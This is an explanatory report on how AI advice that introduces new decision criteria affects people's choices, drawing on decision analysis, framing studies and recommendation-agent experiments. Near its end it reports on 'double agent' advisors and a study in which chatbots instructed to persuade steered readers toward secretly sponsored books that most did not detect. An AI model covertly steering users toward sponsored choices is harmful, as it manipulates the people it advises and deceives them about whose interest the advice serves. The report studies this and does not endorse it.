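# How people respond when AI advice rests on criteria they had never considered

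## How advice that adds a criterion differs from advice that adds a fact

People now ask AI systems which flat to rent, which job to accept and whether to have an operation, questions they once took to friends, brokers and doctors. Most of these systems run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce fluent text, and they usually answer with a recommendation and reasons for it. Sometimes the system corrects a factual mistake the person has made, sometimes it argues that something they already care about deserves more attention, and sometimes it bases its recommendation on a consideration that had never occurred to them.

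Some think advice that adds a criterion can complete a person's judgement, because people who try to list their own objectives leave many out. Others think it can steer the person, because whoever picks the criterion has a large influence on the answer. A more cautious view is that advisors should give only reasons the person already holds. Few experiments have varied novelty itself, by giving some people a familiar reason and others an unfamiliar one for the same recommendation. Most of the evidence comes from studies of related questions, and it is easier to judge their relevance with a precise account of how a new criterion changes a choice.

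### A choice as a weighted sum

The usual picture comes from decision analysis, the study of how to structure hard choices. A criterion is a respect in which someone compares options, such as rent or commuting time; researchers also write of attributes, dimensions or objectives. Each option has a score on each criterion, and each criterion has a weight, which is how much it counts in the overall comparison. In the additive model, the value of an option is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of its criterion:

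value = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

Morton, in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, calls scoring options on each criterion separately a divide-and-conquer strategy, and notes that the scores are typically combined by simple addition. Each criterion has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The British government's *Green Book supplementary guidance* recommends the same procedure to officials who have to compare policies with a mix of monetary and other benefits. Officials measure how far each option meets each criterion, attach explicit weights, and rank the options.

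Hardly anyone choosing a flat does this sum, but the model shows which part of the calculation an argument must change to alter the choice.

Say a renter is choosing between two flats and cares about rent and commute. She scores each flat on both criteria from 0 to 100, with lower rent and a shorter commute scoring higher. Flat A scores 80 on rent and 40 on commute, and flat B scores 50 and 60. She gives the two criteria equal weight, so A comes to 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60 and B to 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 60 = 55. She leans towards A, but an AI advisor recommends B.

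The advisor could correct a score. If the renter has overlooked a direct bus, for example, B's commute score might need to go from 60 to 80. B's total then rises to 65, while A's stays at 60. Or the advisor could argue that commute should count for 0.7 and rent for 0.3, because the renter will make this trip ten times a week. The individual scores stay the same, but A's total falls to 52 and B's rises to 57.

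The advisor could instead bring in a criterion she was not using before, such as quietness. Flat A is above a bar and scores 20 on quietness, while B faces a courtyard and scores 80. Quietness now needs a weight, and since the weights add up to 1, the old ones have to shrink. The simplest method is to shrink them in proportion. If quietness gets a weight of q, then A is worth 60(1 − q) + 20q and B is worth 55(1 − q) + 80q. B overtakes A when 65q is greater than 5, so when q exceeds 1/13, or about 8 per cent. The last row of the table gives quietness a weight of 20 per cent.

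| Argument | Weights | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | rent 0.5, commute 0.5 | 60 | 55 |
| Corrected score: B's commute is 80 | rent 0.5, commute 0.5 | 60 | 65 |
| Changed weight | rent 0.3, commute 0.7 | 52 | 57 |
| New criterion: quietness, A 20 and B 80 | rent 0.4, commute 0.4, quietness 0.2 | 52 | 60 |

Quietness would reach a weight of eight per cent if the renter thought it only a little over a sixth as important as rent. The threshold is this low because the flats scored similarly on the old criteria and differ widely on quietness. If the favourite leads by d points on the old criteria and trails by g points on the new one, the choice reverses once the new criterion's weight passes d/(d + g). Had A led by 30 points instead of 5, the threshold would have been a third of the total weight. A new criterion is therefore most likely to reverse close choices,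 which are plausibly the ones on which people most want advice.

### What the renter has to judge

The renter can judge the corrected score without considering what she wants from a flat. She only has to find out whether the bus exists and how long it takes, which she can do by looking up the timetable or riding the bus one morning. Whether to accept the changed weight depends only on what she wants, but she has experience to judge it by. She has commuted before, knows roughly how much she minds an hour on a train, and can compare the advisor's weight with her own earlier one.

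She has to decide whether quietness matters to her, how the two flats score on it, and how much weight to take from rent and commute to make room for it. She has not answered any of these questions before, and she may not even have a scale for quietness. A weight compares a move from 0 to 100 on one criterion with the same move on another, so "20 per cent for quietness" has no definite meaning until she knows what sort of flat would score 0 and what sort would score 100. If she also takes the scores from the advisor, both the criterion and the flats' scores on it come from the same source.

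When a renter adds quietness to her criteria, the best option can depend on how much weight each older criterion loses. Shrinking rent and commute in proportion is only one possibility. If all the weight for quietness comes out of rent, B takes the lead once quietness has 1/18 of the total, under 6 per cent. If it all comes out of commute, B takes the lead at 1/8, or 12.5 per cent. A renter who gives quietness a tenth of the total weight should therefore choose B in the first case and A in the second. An advisor who only tells her to think about the noise hasn't said which weights to reduce, and she may decide that without noticing.

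A new criterion can also cause trouble if it overlaps with an existing one. If the advisor had proposed "free time in the evening", the comparison would have counted B's shorter commute twice, because that criterion depends largely on commuting time.

The sum also depends on a condition called preferential independence, which Morton treats as critical to the whole method. Roughly, how much more rent the renter would pay for a shorter commute must not depend on how the flats do on any other criterion. A new criterion, such as noise, can break this condition. Suppose she would work from home three days a week in a quiet flat but not in a noisy one. Her commute would then matter less in the quiet flat, so no single weight for commute would be right for both flats. She had no reason to run into this problem while rent and commute were her only criteria.

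A renter who leaves quietness off her list may have thought about noise and decided she didn't mind it, or noise may never have occurred to her. In both cases quietness has a weight of zero, and in arithmetic terms an advisor who suggests it is only proposing to raise that weight. But a renter who has already considered noise has an answer ready, while one who hasn't must work one out, so it seems unwise to assume that they respond in the same way.

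A harder problem is that the number of criteria depends on how finely someone divides them. If the renter had listed "comfort", the news about the bar would have corrected a score on comfort instead of adding a criterion. No formula removes this ambiguity, so a researcher who wants to know whether a criterion was new to the participants has to find out, before they receive the advice, which criteria they were using and how they worded them.

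### Criteria that matter in themselves and criteria that predict

Whether quietness matters in a flat can be a question of values or a question of fact. For a renter who will sleep there, quietness may be a goal criterion, meaning that it matters to her in itself and no outside fact settles whether it counts. For an investor who plans to sell the flat in five years, it is a predictive criterion. It matters only if it helps forecast the resale price, which records of past sales can show.

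The investor can in principle use data to answer all three questions. Quietness matters if it improves the forecast, and each flat's quietness can be measured. Refitting the forecasting formula with quietness included shows how much weight the older criteria lose. If noisy streets also tend to be far from stations, for example, part of the weight that distance used to carry passes to noise, and the sales records determine how much. The investor may dislike the result, or think the sample too small, but has data to check.

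The renter can also measure the noise from the bar, and she can be wrong about it. She would learn something about how much it bothers her by living in the flat for a year. But none of this determines how much rent a quiet bedroom is worth. After a year she may have got used to the bar, and that would be little evidence of whether she was right to discount the noise.

"A better decision" therefore has two meanings. With a predictive criterion, it is the decision that more often leads to the outcome the person wanted, which a researcher can measure by counting outcomes. A goal criterion requires another standard. One candidate is the person's deliberated judgement, meaning what she would hold after considering all the relevant arguments and counter-arguments, but that is much harder to observe than a sale price. Evidence that a new criterion improved someone's forecasts therefore doesn't show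 that new criteria improve choices about how to live.

Many criteria combine a factual claim with a value. An advisor who argues that street noise ruins sleep is recommending quietness because it predicts something the renter already values. The renter can check whether noise ruins sleep, but not whether sleep is valuable.

### Changing a belief and changing its importance

Researchers in political communication draw a similar distinction. Many of them model an attitude, such as a person's opinion of a policy, as the sum of her beliefs about it, each weighted by its importance. In older theories, persuasion changes a belief, for instance by showing that a tax will cost more than people thought. Framing, which means presenting an issue so that certain considerations stand out, can change opinion without changing those beliefs.

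In the classic demonstration, *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997) showed participants one of two local news stories about a rally by the Ku Klux Klan, the American white supremacist organisation. One story treated the rally as a matter of free speech, the other as a disruption of public order. Participants who watched the free speech story expressed more tolerance for the Klan. A second experiment using a simulated electronic news service gave the same result.

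In follow-up measurements, Nelson and colleagues found that the stories worked by changing how important participants thought public order was. They also tested whether the stories had made free speech or public order easier to bring to mind relative to the other, and found no such effect. In the terms of the flat example, the framing changed the weight participants gave a criterion rather than reminding them of one they had forgotten.

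This makes the experiment good evidence that a speaker can change a choice without correcting a fact, but only indirect evidence about new criteria. Participants would already have been familiar with free speech and public order before they saw the news story. The same limit applies to most of this literature because, as Hartman and Weber (2009) point out in *Who Said What?*, issue frames usually draw on familiar considerations, such as the core values of a political culture. A message can also change what people consider, as well as how much weight they give it. But when a criterion is new, a person has to think of it before giving it any weight, and the Klan experiments did not test that step.

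The size and reliability of framing effects also depend on circumstances. Amsalem and Zoizner's *Real, but Limited* combined 138 experiments on political framing and reached the conclusion in its title. Hartman and Weber used the Klan rally example again with 274 students, who read an argument about free speech or public order attributed to either a liberal or a conservative speaker. Among students who identified strongly with one side, the frame made a difference only when the speaker came from that side. In one version of the analysis, the public order frame lowered support for the rally by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 when a liberal addressed liberals, and by 0.43 when a conservative addressed conservatives. The effect was close to zero when speaker and reader were on opposite sides. A second experiment showed both frames to another 259 students and gave mixed results. If the weight people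 give even familiar criteria depends on who urges them, there is little reason to expect that people will judge an unfamiliar criterion from an AI system on its content alone.

### What studies of AI advice measure

For a new criterion, the natural thing to measure would be take-up, meaning whether the person gives the criterion some weight in her own decision. Most experiments on AI advice instead measure reliance, which is how often a person follows the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers from this field, 20 of which had participants decide alone, then see the AI system's advice, and then revise their decision if they wished. Researchers can use this design to calculate the agreement fraction, which is the share of decisions that match the advice, and the switch fraction, which is the share in which participants change their first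 decision after seeing the advice.

To judge whether following the advice was a good idea, which neither figure shows, researchers count over-reliance (following wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). They have traditionally counted a participant as over-reliant if the participant was already wrong, received wrong advice and kept the same answer, even though the advice changed nothing.

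A newer pair of measures, in use since 2023, covers only cases where the person and the system disagreed at first. Relative AI reliance is how often people who began with a wrong answer and received correct advice switched to the correct answer. Relative self-reliance is how often people who began with the correct answer and received wrong advice kept their answer. If participants took correct advice in 30 of 50 such cases and resisted wrong advice in 15 of 20, the two figures would be 60 and 75 per cent. Together, the measures separate the ability to judge advice from a general readiness to follow it.

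All of these measures of error need a right answer that the researcher knows beforehand, so they suit corrected facts and predictive criteria. When the criterion is a goal, a researcher can count how many renters switched to flat B but has no answer key to show whether too many did. The participants are also a problem, because 20 of the 22 papers relied on lay people or crowd workers, often for tasks in which they had no expertise or stake. People judging an imaginary flat would also lack a stake, since they wouldn't have to live with noise from the bar downstairs.

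Reliance can also occur without take-up, or the reverse. A renter who accepts that quietness matters and gives it 5 per cent will still choose A, by 58 points to 56.25, and a researcher studying switching would conclude that the advice had no effect. Another renter may move to B only because the system recommended it, without considering quietness, and the researcher would count the advice as a success. To tell take-up from reliance, the researcher has to ask for weights before and after the advice, or offer each renter a new pair of flats that differ in noise and see which she chooses without help.

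A justification is the set of reasons an advisor gives for its recommendation, whether or not those reasons produced it. It may be a feature-based explanation, which shows how much each input counted in a model's prediction, or a narrative explanation, which is prose, now usually written by a language model. Either can be wrong about how the advisor reached the recommendation. Raees and Papangelis note that explanations may oversimplify or misrepresent the underlying decision, and that a correct prediction can come with an incorrect explanation, or the other way round.

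When advice introduces a new criterion, the reasons it gives can differ from the reasons behind the recommendation even if every statement in it is true. A letting site might rank flat B first because the landlord pays for the position, then have a language model write a case for B that includes its quiet courtyard. The description may be accurate, and the renter may be glad to have learned about the courtyard, but quietness had no part in the ranking. If she concludes that the site favours quiet flats, she will be misled in her next search.

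## The view that new criteria supply what people forgot they wanted

When the renter reads that flat A is above a bar, she may think at once that of course she needs quiet, and wonder how she left it off her list. If so, she already cared about quiet but hadn't thought of it, and the advisor hasn't changed what she wants. A choice that takes quiet into account is then closer to her own judgement than the one she was about to make. Decision analysts have made the best-developed case that this happens often.

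### Objectives before options

Ralph Keeney, an American decision analyst, set out an approach called value-focused thinking in a 1992 book of that name. People tend to start from the options in front of them, such as two flats or three job offers, and look for differences between them. Keeney wants them to start from their objectives, which are criteria with a direction, such as "minimise commuting time". He advises them to write down as many of these as they can before they compare the options or think up better ones.

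The order matters because the options determine which differences a person notices. A renter comparing two flats on the same street has no reason to think about the neighbourhood, although it might have been a good reason to look at a third flat elsewhere.

Keeney also separates fundamental objectives, which a person wants for their own sake, from means objectives, which she wants for what they lead to. This is close to the distinction between goal criteria and predictive criteria. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) point out in *Generating Objectives* that the same objective can be either kind, depending on the person, as quietness was for the renter and the investor. Fundamental objectives belong in the weighted sum, while means objectives are more useful for inventing options. Anyone who puts both in the sum will count some benefits twice.

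All of this assumes that people can state their objectives. *VDDM*, a thesis on the method, lists seven areas where value-focused thinking falls short in practice, including getting people to articulate their values. Before 2008, researchers mostly assumed that someone who knew a subject well could list what mattered to her in it.

### What business students left off their lists

Bond and colleagues tested this assumption on decisions that their participants knew well. In the first study, 84 full-time MBA students imagined that they had yet to choose a business school and wrote down every objective relevant to the choice. They then ticked the objectives that were relevant to them on a list of 28, which included "geographic location" and "availability of electives", and matched the ticked items to what they had written. One written phrase could match several items, so students were not penalized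 for writing in general terms. Any ticked item without a match counted as an omission.

The second study used the same decision, a slightly longer master list and 102 students on an executive MBA programme. The third asked 33 first-year MBA students about a decision they were actually facing, as they were looking for summer internships at the time. They had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people. The table gives averages for the students who completed each study.

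| Decision | Students | Ticked as relevant | Already on own list | Ticked only after seeing the master list | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA programme, full-time students | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 56% |
| MBA programme, executive students | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 54% |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 53% |

The paper's abstract puts the omitted share at "nearly half", but these averages come to slightly more than half. Laziness doesn't seem to explain the omissions. If it did, the students who wrote the least should have ticked the most new items, but there was no such pattern in the first study.

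The omitted criteria were often important to the students. In the internship study, students rated every relevant criterion from 1 to 9, giving an average of 6.8 to those they had omitted and 7.4 to those they had listed. In the first study, 71 per cent of students had omitted at least one of the five criteria they later ranked highest, and 10 per cent had omitted the one they ranked first. In the second, where students did the ranking a week later, the figures were 79 and 35 per cent.

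Still, "almost as important" is a slight overstatement. Omitted criteria made up 56 per cent of everything the first group ticked, but only 28 per cent of the average student's top five (1.4 of the five). People do forget things that matter to them, but less often than they forget things that don't.

Keeney had seen something similar at Seagate Technology, a disc-drive maker that had bought about a dozen software firms and wanted to turn them into one company. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders and society, and sent each one a written list of their objectives to correct. The combined list contained 39 objectives. The average executive had named about 14 of them, and only one had named more than half. The executives agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted to achieve.

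This case is weaker evidence than the student studies. The managers endorsed the 39-item list as a group, as a statement of the company's aims, and none of them ticked the items in private. Pooling 12 people's answers also produces a list longer than the typical answer, whether the managers forgot things or wanted different things.

### Forgotten, or accepted on sight

A student who ticks "availability of electives" may be remembering that she cares about electives, or she may be agreeing with a sensible-looking phrase someone has shown her. The first explanation gives much more support to the view that new criteria complete a person's judgement.

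Some of the evidence counts against the idea that students merely agreed with what they were shown. They left about half of each master list unticked, and because they were anonymous, they had little reason to tick items just to look thorough. In the second study, they also had to rank some criteria below others, and after a week they would have found it harder to remember which ones were their own.

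As a further check in the internship study, Bond and colleagues added a bogus criterion to the ones students rated, "allows me to mentor other employees", which no student had mentioned. It received an average of 2.9 out of 9. They also added "helps me improve my communication skills", which only five students had ticked, and it received 4.7. Students were therefore reading the items and telling them apart, and didn't give omitted criteria a 6.8 just to be polite.

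But the bogus criterion appeared only at the rating stage, not on the master list, so nobody could have ticked it. The low rating shows that students could reject an odd item they had not already endorsed. It doesn't show how many plausible but irrelevant items they would have ticked. Putting a few such items on the master list would have been a better test.

A high rating also doesn't show when the student began to care. Suppose she had never thought about electives, read the phrase, and decided on the spot that they mattered a great deal. She would honestly rate them 8, just as she would if she had cared for years and forgotten. The ratings rule out careless ticking, but they can't distinguish an old preference from one the list has just created. A new preference may be a good one, and it might well survive as part of her deliberated judgement, but the list would then have done more than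 remind her of what she already wanted.

People can also use a criterion without listing it. A renter who never writes down "quiet" may still turn down flat A because of the noise when she visits. The students in the first two studies had already chosen a business school, and some of the criteria missing from their lists may have played a part in that choice, so the omitted criteria were not necessarily new to them. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions.

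Ratings may be even harder to interpret when the list comes out of a conversation with an AI system. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants faced a decision between personal advancement and commitments to someone close to them. Some discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a control group read fixed considerations produced by the same models. Talking to a model temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. Both considerations would already have been familiar to participants, so the study is only indirect evidence about new criteria. But if a short conversation can change how much people say a familiar value matters, a rating taken straight afterwards is weak evidence of what they wanted beforehand.

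### Thinking too narrowly and thinking too shallowly

This view would be more convincing if people could produce the missing criteria without seeing them on a list. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) looked for the reasons people fail to do this, then tried to get them to do it.

Students listed their criteria for buying a poster, ticked items on a master list, and then explained why their own lists had missed so many. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, 49 per cent described thinking too narrowly, by fixing on a few aspects of the choice, and another 36 per cent described thinking too shallowly, by not giving it enough thought.

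Bond and colleagues then went back to their 2008 data for firmer evidence of narrowness. They sorted each master list into four categories and ranked the categories for each student by how many criteria she had listed in each herself. In the first study, students had listed an average of 2.60 criteria in their top category and 0.58 in their bottom one. The paper's model predicted 1.84 and 1.36 if categories made no difference.

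This comparison is less persuasive than it looks, because ranking the categories by the number of listed criteria creates a gap even if students list criteria at random. Suppose a student ticks 14 criteria, which fall into the four categories as four, four, three and three, and her own list contains six of them picked at random. On average, the category with the most listed criteria will contain about 2.5 of them, and the one with the fewest about 0.6. The calculation is rough, because real students varied in how many criteria they ticked and listed, but it comes very close to the observed figures without assuming any narrow thinking.

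The experiments with prompts are more informative. In one, 20 doctoral students listed their criteria for choosing a dissertation topic, then tried again under headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". On the master list they ticked, on average, 12.3 criteria missing from their first attempt, and 2.9 of these matched something they had added under the headings. So the headings helped students produce about a quarter of the missing criteria before seeing them on the list. They rated their additions at 7.3 out of 9, close to the 7.7 they gave their original criteria. This is probably the best evidence in either paper that people forget things they already want, though it comes from a very small group.

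A larger experiment compared six prompts among 295 MBA students, who had listed an average of 6.4 criteria for choosing an internship. Students who were simply asked to review their list and add anything missing added an average of only 0.55 criteria. Those who read that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives at first, and that the missing ones are just as important, added 2.77. When the same message came with a request for at least three, six or nine more, students added 3.08, 3.90 and 4.87 respectively. Students who got the message with category headings added 3.56, which was not reliably more than with the message alone.

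Students rated the added criteria about as highly as their original ones (7.23 against 7.28). But most of them had just read that missing objectives are equally important, which may partly explain the ratings. Students also added more criteria when asked for more, but they may have either searched their memories harder or invented criteria to fill the lines.

In a study with 158 MBA students, one prompt backfired. Students who saw four sample criteria before writing their own, including "school reputation" and "faculty reputation", left out an average of 10.8 criteria that they later ticked, compared with 7.9 for students who started from a blank page. Memory researchers have similarly found that seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall. Bond and colleagues therefore advise people to consult a master list only after writing their own. An AI system that opens with a recommendation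 and three reasons reverses that order, and it could leave the renter with a less complete picture of what she wants even if every reason is sound.

### Whether a language model can write the missing half

Most personal decisions don't come with a master list of objectives, but a language model can write one for any of them in seconds. *ChatGPT vs. Experts* (Simon and Siebert, 2025) examines how good such lists are, using six decision problems from the journal *Decision Analysis*. The problems ranged from evacuating large buildings to choosing which drugs to develop, and experienced analysts had already published a carefully argued set of objectives for each.

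For each problem, Simon and Siebert gave GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, a one-sentence request and then a detailed one that explained what a good set looks like. They scored the 12 resulting sets from 1 to 7 on nine qualities drawn from Keeney's work, and at least one author of each original paper reviewed the scores.

| Quality | What it requires | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Everyone involved can follow it | 6.25 |
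| Controllable | The choice of option affects it | 5 |
| Measurable | A clear measure exists | 5 |
| Operational | People can get the information they need | 5 |
| Essential | Choosing the best option requires every item | 3 |
| Nonredundant | Nothing counts twice | 3 |
| Complete | Nothing important is missing | 2.75 |
| Decomposable | People can judge each item separately | 2.75 |
| Concise | Similar items form one group | 2 |

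Most of the objectives were sound individually, but the sets were poor. Eleven of the 12 sets contained exactly 20 items, and many of the items were means objectives, which the detailed request had explicitly excluded. For automated driving, the model proposed minimising response time, which matters only because it makes the car safer, and left out speed and comfort. For evacuating buildings, it left out the risks to rescuers and the effects on friends and relatives.

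The detailed request barely helped, raising 15 of the 54 scores, mostly by half a point, and lowering six. On two of the problems, Simon and Siebert also gave the model advice on how to think of objectives and an expert critique of its first attempt. Together these cut each set to six items and removed much of the redundancy. They did much less to help the model find missing items, as completeness rose only from 3 to 4 on one problem and fell from 5 to 4.5 on the other.

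How much this matters depends on what the list is for. A renter who wants reminders can ignore a redundant item, which becomes a real problem only once she gives every item a weight. Nor does she need a complete list, as long as it contains something she has forgotten. Keeney, who looked at the two evacuation lists, judged that both were "better than most individuals could create", though unfit for a proper analysis. But Simon and Siebert did not compare the model with unaided people, or check whether it supplied the criteria that people tend to omit. A model that reliably lists rent, commute and size would score well on each item without reminding the renter of anything she had forgotten.

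The study also left out personal decisions, on the grounds that people's preferences differ too much for any published list to serve as a standard. That choice was sensible, but it means the results provide little direct evidence about decisions such as those about flats, jobs or operations.

They are also out of date. Simon and Siebert ran some of their prompts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2 and found broadly the same pattern, but newer models have since replaced all three. There seems to be no direct replication with current models. The closest follow-up is *Assessing the Quality of Large Language Models and Human Inputs*, in which Abbas, Hupman and Monger (2026) propose a framework for judging what models and people each contribute to a decision, with two case studies. There is also a hint that models' lists of criteria are still incomplete. In the case studies for *CritLens*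 (2026), a system that helps people find criteria in written reviews, the first set of criteria from a language model had a coverage rate below 60 per cent.

### Showing an option instead of naming a criterion

An AI system can also prompt people to state a criterion without mentioning it first. In *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2006) describe a student housing search tool they built to do this. The user states a few preferences, looks at some flats, and responds to what she sees. The tool shows the flats that best fit her stated preferences, plus a few that would become the best if she also cared about something she hadn't mentioned.

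In their worked example, a student asks only for low rent. The cheapest option is a furnished room for 400 francs, 17 minutes from the university. She would also like an unfurnished place within ten minutes, but hasn't said so. For each criterion she hasn't mentioned, the tool assumes a 50 per cent chance that she has a preference. It then estimates the chance, d, that such a preference would lift a given flat above everything cheaper. The chance that some unstated preference makes the flat her favourite is

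1 − (1 − 0.5 × d₁) × (1 − 0.5 × d₂) × …

with one bracket for each unmentioned criterion. For an unfurnished studio at 600 francs, five minutes away, d is 0.5 for the type of accommodation, 0.2 for distance and 0.5 for furnishing. The result is 1 − 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.75, or about 0.49. A furnished room at 500 francs, 32 minutes away, scores only 0.125, because it differs from the cheapest room in distance alone. So the tool shows her the studio, and she may then realise what she had left out.

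Asking her directly can go wrong. If the tool asked whether she wanted a room, a studio or an apartment, she might say "apartment" only because apartments are usually unfurnished. Her answer would be a means objective, and it would lower the ranking of the studio she really wants.

Viappiani and colleagues put two versions of the tool online for students looking for housing in the winter of 2004–2005. Among 63 active users, those who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences to their initial ones, compared with 0.64 for those who didn't. In a supervised study with 40 students, the researchers also measured accuracy. Each student chose a flat with the tool, then examined all 100 flats in detail and said which was best. Suggestions increased the chance of choosing that flat with the tool by up to 78 per cent, for about the same effort. This is a relative increase, so a success rate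 of 40 per cent would rise to about 71 per cent. In a related experiment, *Evaluating Preference-Based Search Tools* (2006) found that tools that had users respond to examples were almost three times as accurate as ordinary search forms.

This is in some ways stronger evidence than the master lists, because the students stated the extra preferences themselves, in response to a flat rather than a phrase. The researchers could also check the students' choices against the review of all 100 flats. But the criteria were things like rent, distance and whether the kitchen was shared, and every student would have known that flats differ in these ways. The study therefore shows that people leave familiar criteria unstated, and is weaker evidence about criteria that had never occurred to them.

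Viappiani and colleagues, too, think that people who don't know the market construct their preferences as they learn what is available, rather than arriving with a full set. A student who sees the studio may remember that she already owns a bed and a desk, or she may start to want a five-minute walk because the screen has just offered her one. Her final review can't show which happened, because she does it after seeing the suggestions, and an attribute may matter more to her simply because it was displayed.

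## The view that whoever picks the criterion steers the choice

If an attribute can matter more to people simply because a screen displays it, whoever decides what the screen displays has some control over what people choose, even without lying. The landlord of flat B could pay an advisor to win the renter over, and the advisor could do it by telling her only about the bar under flat A and the courtyard behind B.

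An advisor who wants the renter to take a particular flat can usually find true points in its favour. Suppose the flats differ in ten further respects that would interest her, and each is as likely to favour A as B. The chance that none of them favours B is then 1 in 1,024, and the same is true for A. The advisor can mention only the respects that favour the preferred flat, without saying anything false.

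### Politicians who win by adding a dimension

The political scientist William Riker studied how politicians do this. In *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), he called it heresthetic, a word he made from the Greek for choosing. He distinguished it from rhetoric, which is an attempt to change people's minds about a question, because heresthetic changes the situation so that people vote differently while keeping their opinions. Its forms, in Riker's account, include controlling the agenda, voting strategically and introducing a new dimension, or what this report calls a new criterion.

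One of his cases is a US Senate vote from 1970. The Defense Department planned to move nerve gas from Okinawa, a Japanese island then under American control, to a depot in Oregon. Warren Magnuson, a senator from neighbouring Washington, wanted to stop the shipment, but colleagues from distant states had little reason to care about danger to the Northwest. So Magnuson appealed to the Senate's role in treaties. The Senate had already told the president that it expected a say in any agreement with Japan over Okinawa, and Magnuson argued that moving the gas would pre-empt this. The Senate voted to ban the shipment.

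Invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a senator from a distant state gives military convenience a weight of 0.8 and safety in the Northwest a weight of 0.2. If shipping the gas scores 80 on convenience and 10 on safety, and blocking it scores 40 and 90, shipping wins by 66 to 50. Suppose the senator then also considers the Senate's authority, on which shipping scores 0 and blocking scores 100. By the rule d/(d + g), with d = 16 and g = 100, the senator changes sides without changing their opinion of nerve gas once authority has more than 16/116 of the total weight, or about 14 per cent.

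Senators have some protection against being steered by whoever picks the criterion. They know that their colleagues are trying to win, and opponents can answer with a criterion of their own. A renter who asks an AI system for advice usually hears only one side and may not realize it.

### The tent experiment

Consumer researchers Gerald Häubl and Kyle Murray published an experiment in 2003 on what happens when a program selects the criteria, which they also describe in a chapter of *Online Consumer Psychology* (2005), edited by Haugtvedt, Machleit and Yalch. Participants shopped for a backpacking tent in an online store with a recommendation agent, a program that sorts products by how much shoppers say they care about certain attributes. One group told the agent how much they cared about weight and warranty, and the other about durability and fly fabric, the material of the tent's outer sheet.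 The agent ranked the tents on each group's two attributes alone, although shoppers could still look at every tent.

Most participants chose a tent that was better on the attributes the agent had asked about. The effect was strongest in a version of the store where the more durable tents were also heavier, so shoppers had to choose between durability and low weight. There, the vast majority chose a tent that was better on the attributes the agent had included. The effect disappeared in another version, where the more durable tents were also lighter.

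Participants then chose between pairs of tents without the agent. Shoppers whose preferences the agent had affected still showed a 48 per cent greater preference for the attributes it had included than for those it had left out. This figure is relative and excludes shoppers the agent had not affected. Because the choices were part of the same study, they show that the effect continued without the agent, but not that it would last for months.

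Häubl and Murray considered three explanations. The first is priming, in which a question brings an attribute to mind and so makes it count for more. Murray and Häubl's chapter describes a study from another laboratory in which participants shopped for a sofa after seeing a web page with either clouds or pennies in the background. Those who saw pennies preferred cheaper, less comfortable sofas. The second explanation is the format of the list. Sorting tents by durability makes durability easy to use, and people tend to use information in the form in which they receive it. The third is that shoppers assume a store wouldn't ask about warranties unless they mattered to other buyers, and so give warranties more weight themselves.

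The chapter favours the third explanation, arguing that the first two cannot explain why the effect vanished in the store without trade-offs. That argument is doubtful. If light tents are also durable, a shopper who cares only about weight and one who cares only about durability will choose much the same tent, so a change in how much shoppers value each feature would barely affect their choices, whatever caused it. The later choices between pairs are better evidence, because they involved no sorted list and priming usually wears off. But a shopper who has just picked a durable tent also has a reason to keep thinking durability is important, so all three explanations remain possible.

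Häubl and Murray also varied the explanation they gave participants for why the agent asked about these attributes. One group read a sentence saying that other consumers had rated the attributes highly important. A second group read that the attributes had been chosen at random, and a third that other consumers had rated them unimportant but that they deserved some attention. The first group searched for an average of 63 seconds, about a quarter less than the second group (82 seconds) and the third (84 seconds). It also looked at fewer tents, an average of 7.75, compared with 9.00 in the second group and 9.64 in the third.

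Anyone who has carried a tent knows that weight matters, but many shoppers may never have considered the fly fabric. The experiment didn't separate familiar attributes from unfamiliar ones, so it is only indirect evidence about new criteria. If shoppers do treat an agent's questions as a sign of what matters, the effect should be largest where they have the least experience.

### Advisors that also work for the seller

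Häubl and Murray's agent had nothing to gain from selling a particular tent. Murray (2006), in *Double Agents*, examined agents built both to help buyers and to steer them, such as General Motors' Auto Choice Advisor. *Double Agents* compares them to a sales clerk or a mechanic, whom people consult despite knowing about the bias because the advice saves time and trouble. The 2005 chapter warns that shoppers may overestimate their ability to correct for the bias. Correcting for it is particularly hard when the bias lies in the choice of criteria, because the buyer has no false statement to catch. For example, a carmaker whose cars accelerate well but often break down has a reason to ask about acceleration and leave out repairs.

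Criteria can also influence a choice when nobody intends it. *The paradox of platform recommendations* (Pires et al., 2025) distinguishes strategic bias, where a platform steers consumers towards particular products, from design bias, which arises because somebody has to decide which attributes an algorithm should prioritise. Designers tend to include attributes that they can express as numbers, so the pleasures of owning a product may get less attention. In an experiment reported in *When Electronic Recommendation Agents Backfire* (Lajos, Chattopadhyay and Sengupta, 2008), people who used a recommendation agent gave too much weight to practical attributes and too little to enjoyable ones, and were less satisfied with their choices in the long run.

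Language models make much more capable double agents because they can produce arguments. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. A random fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any promotion and which books had benefited. The last column shows the share of the books they named that were sponsored, counted as zero for anyone who had noticed no promotion.

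| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
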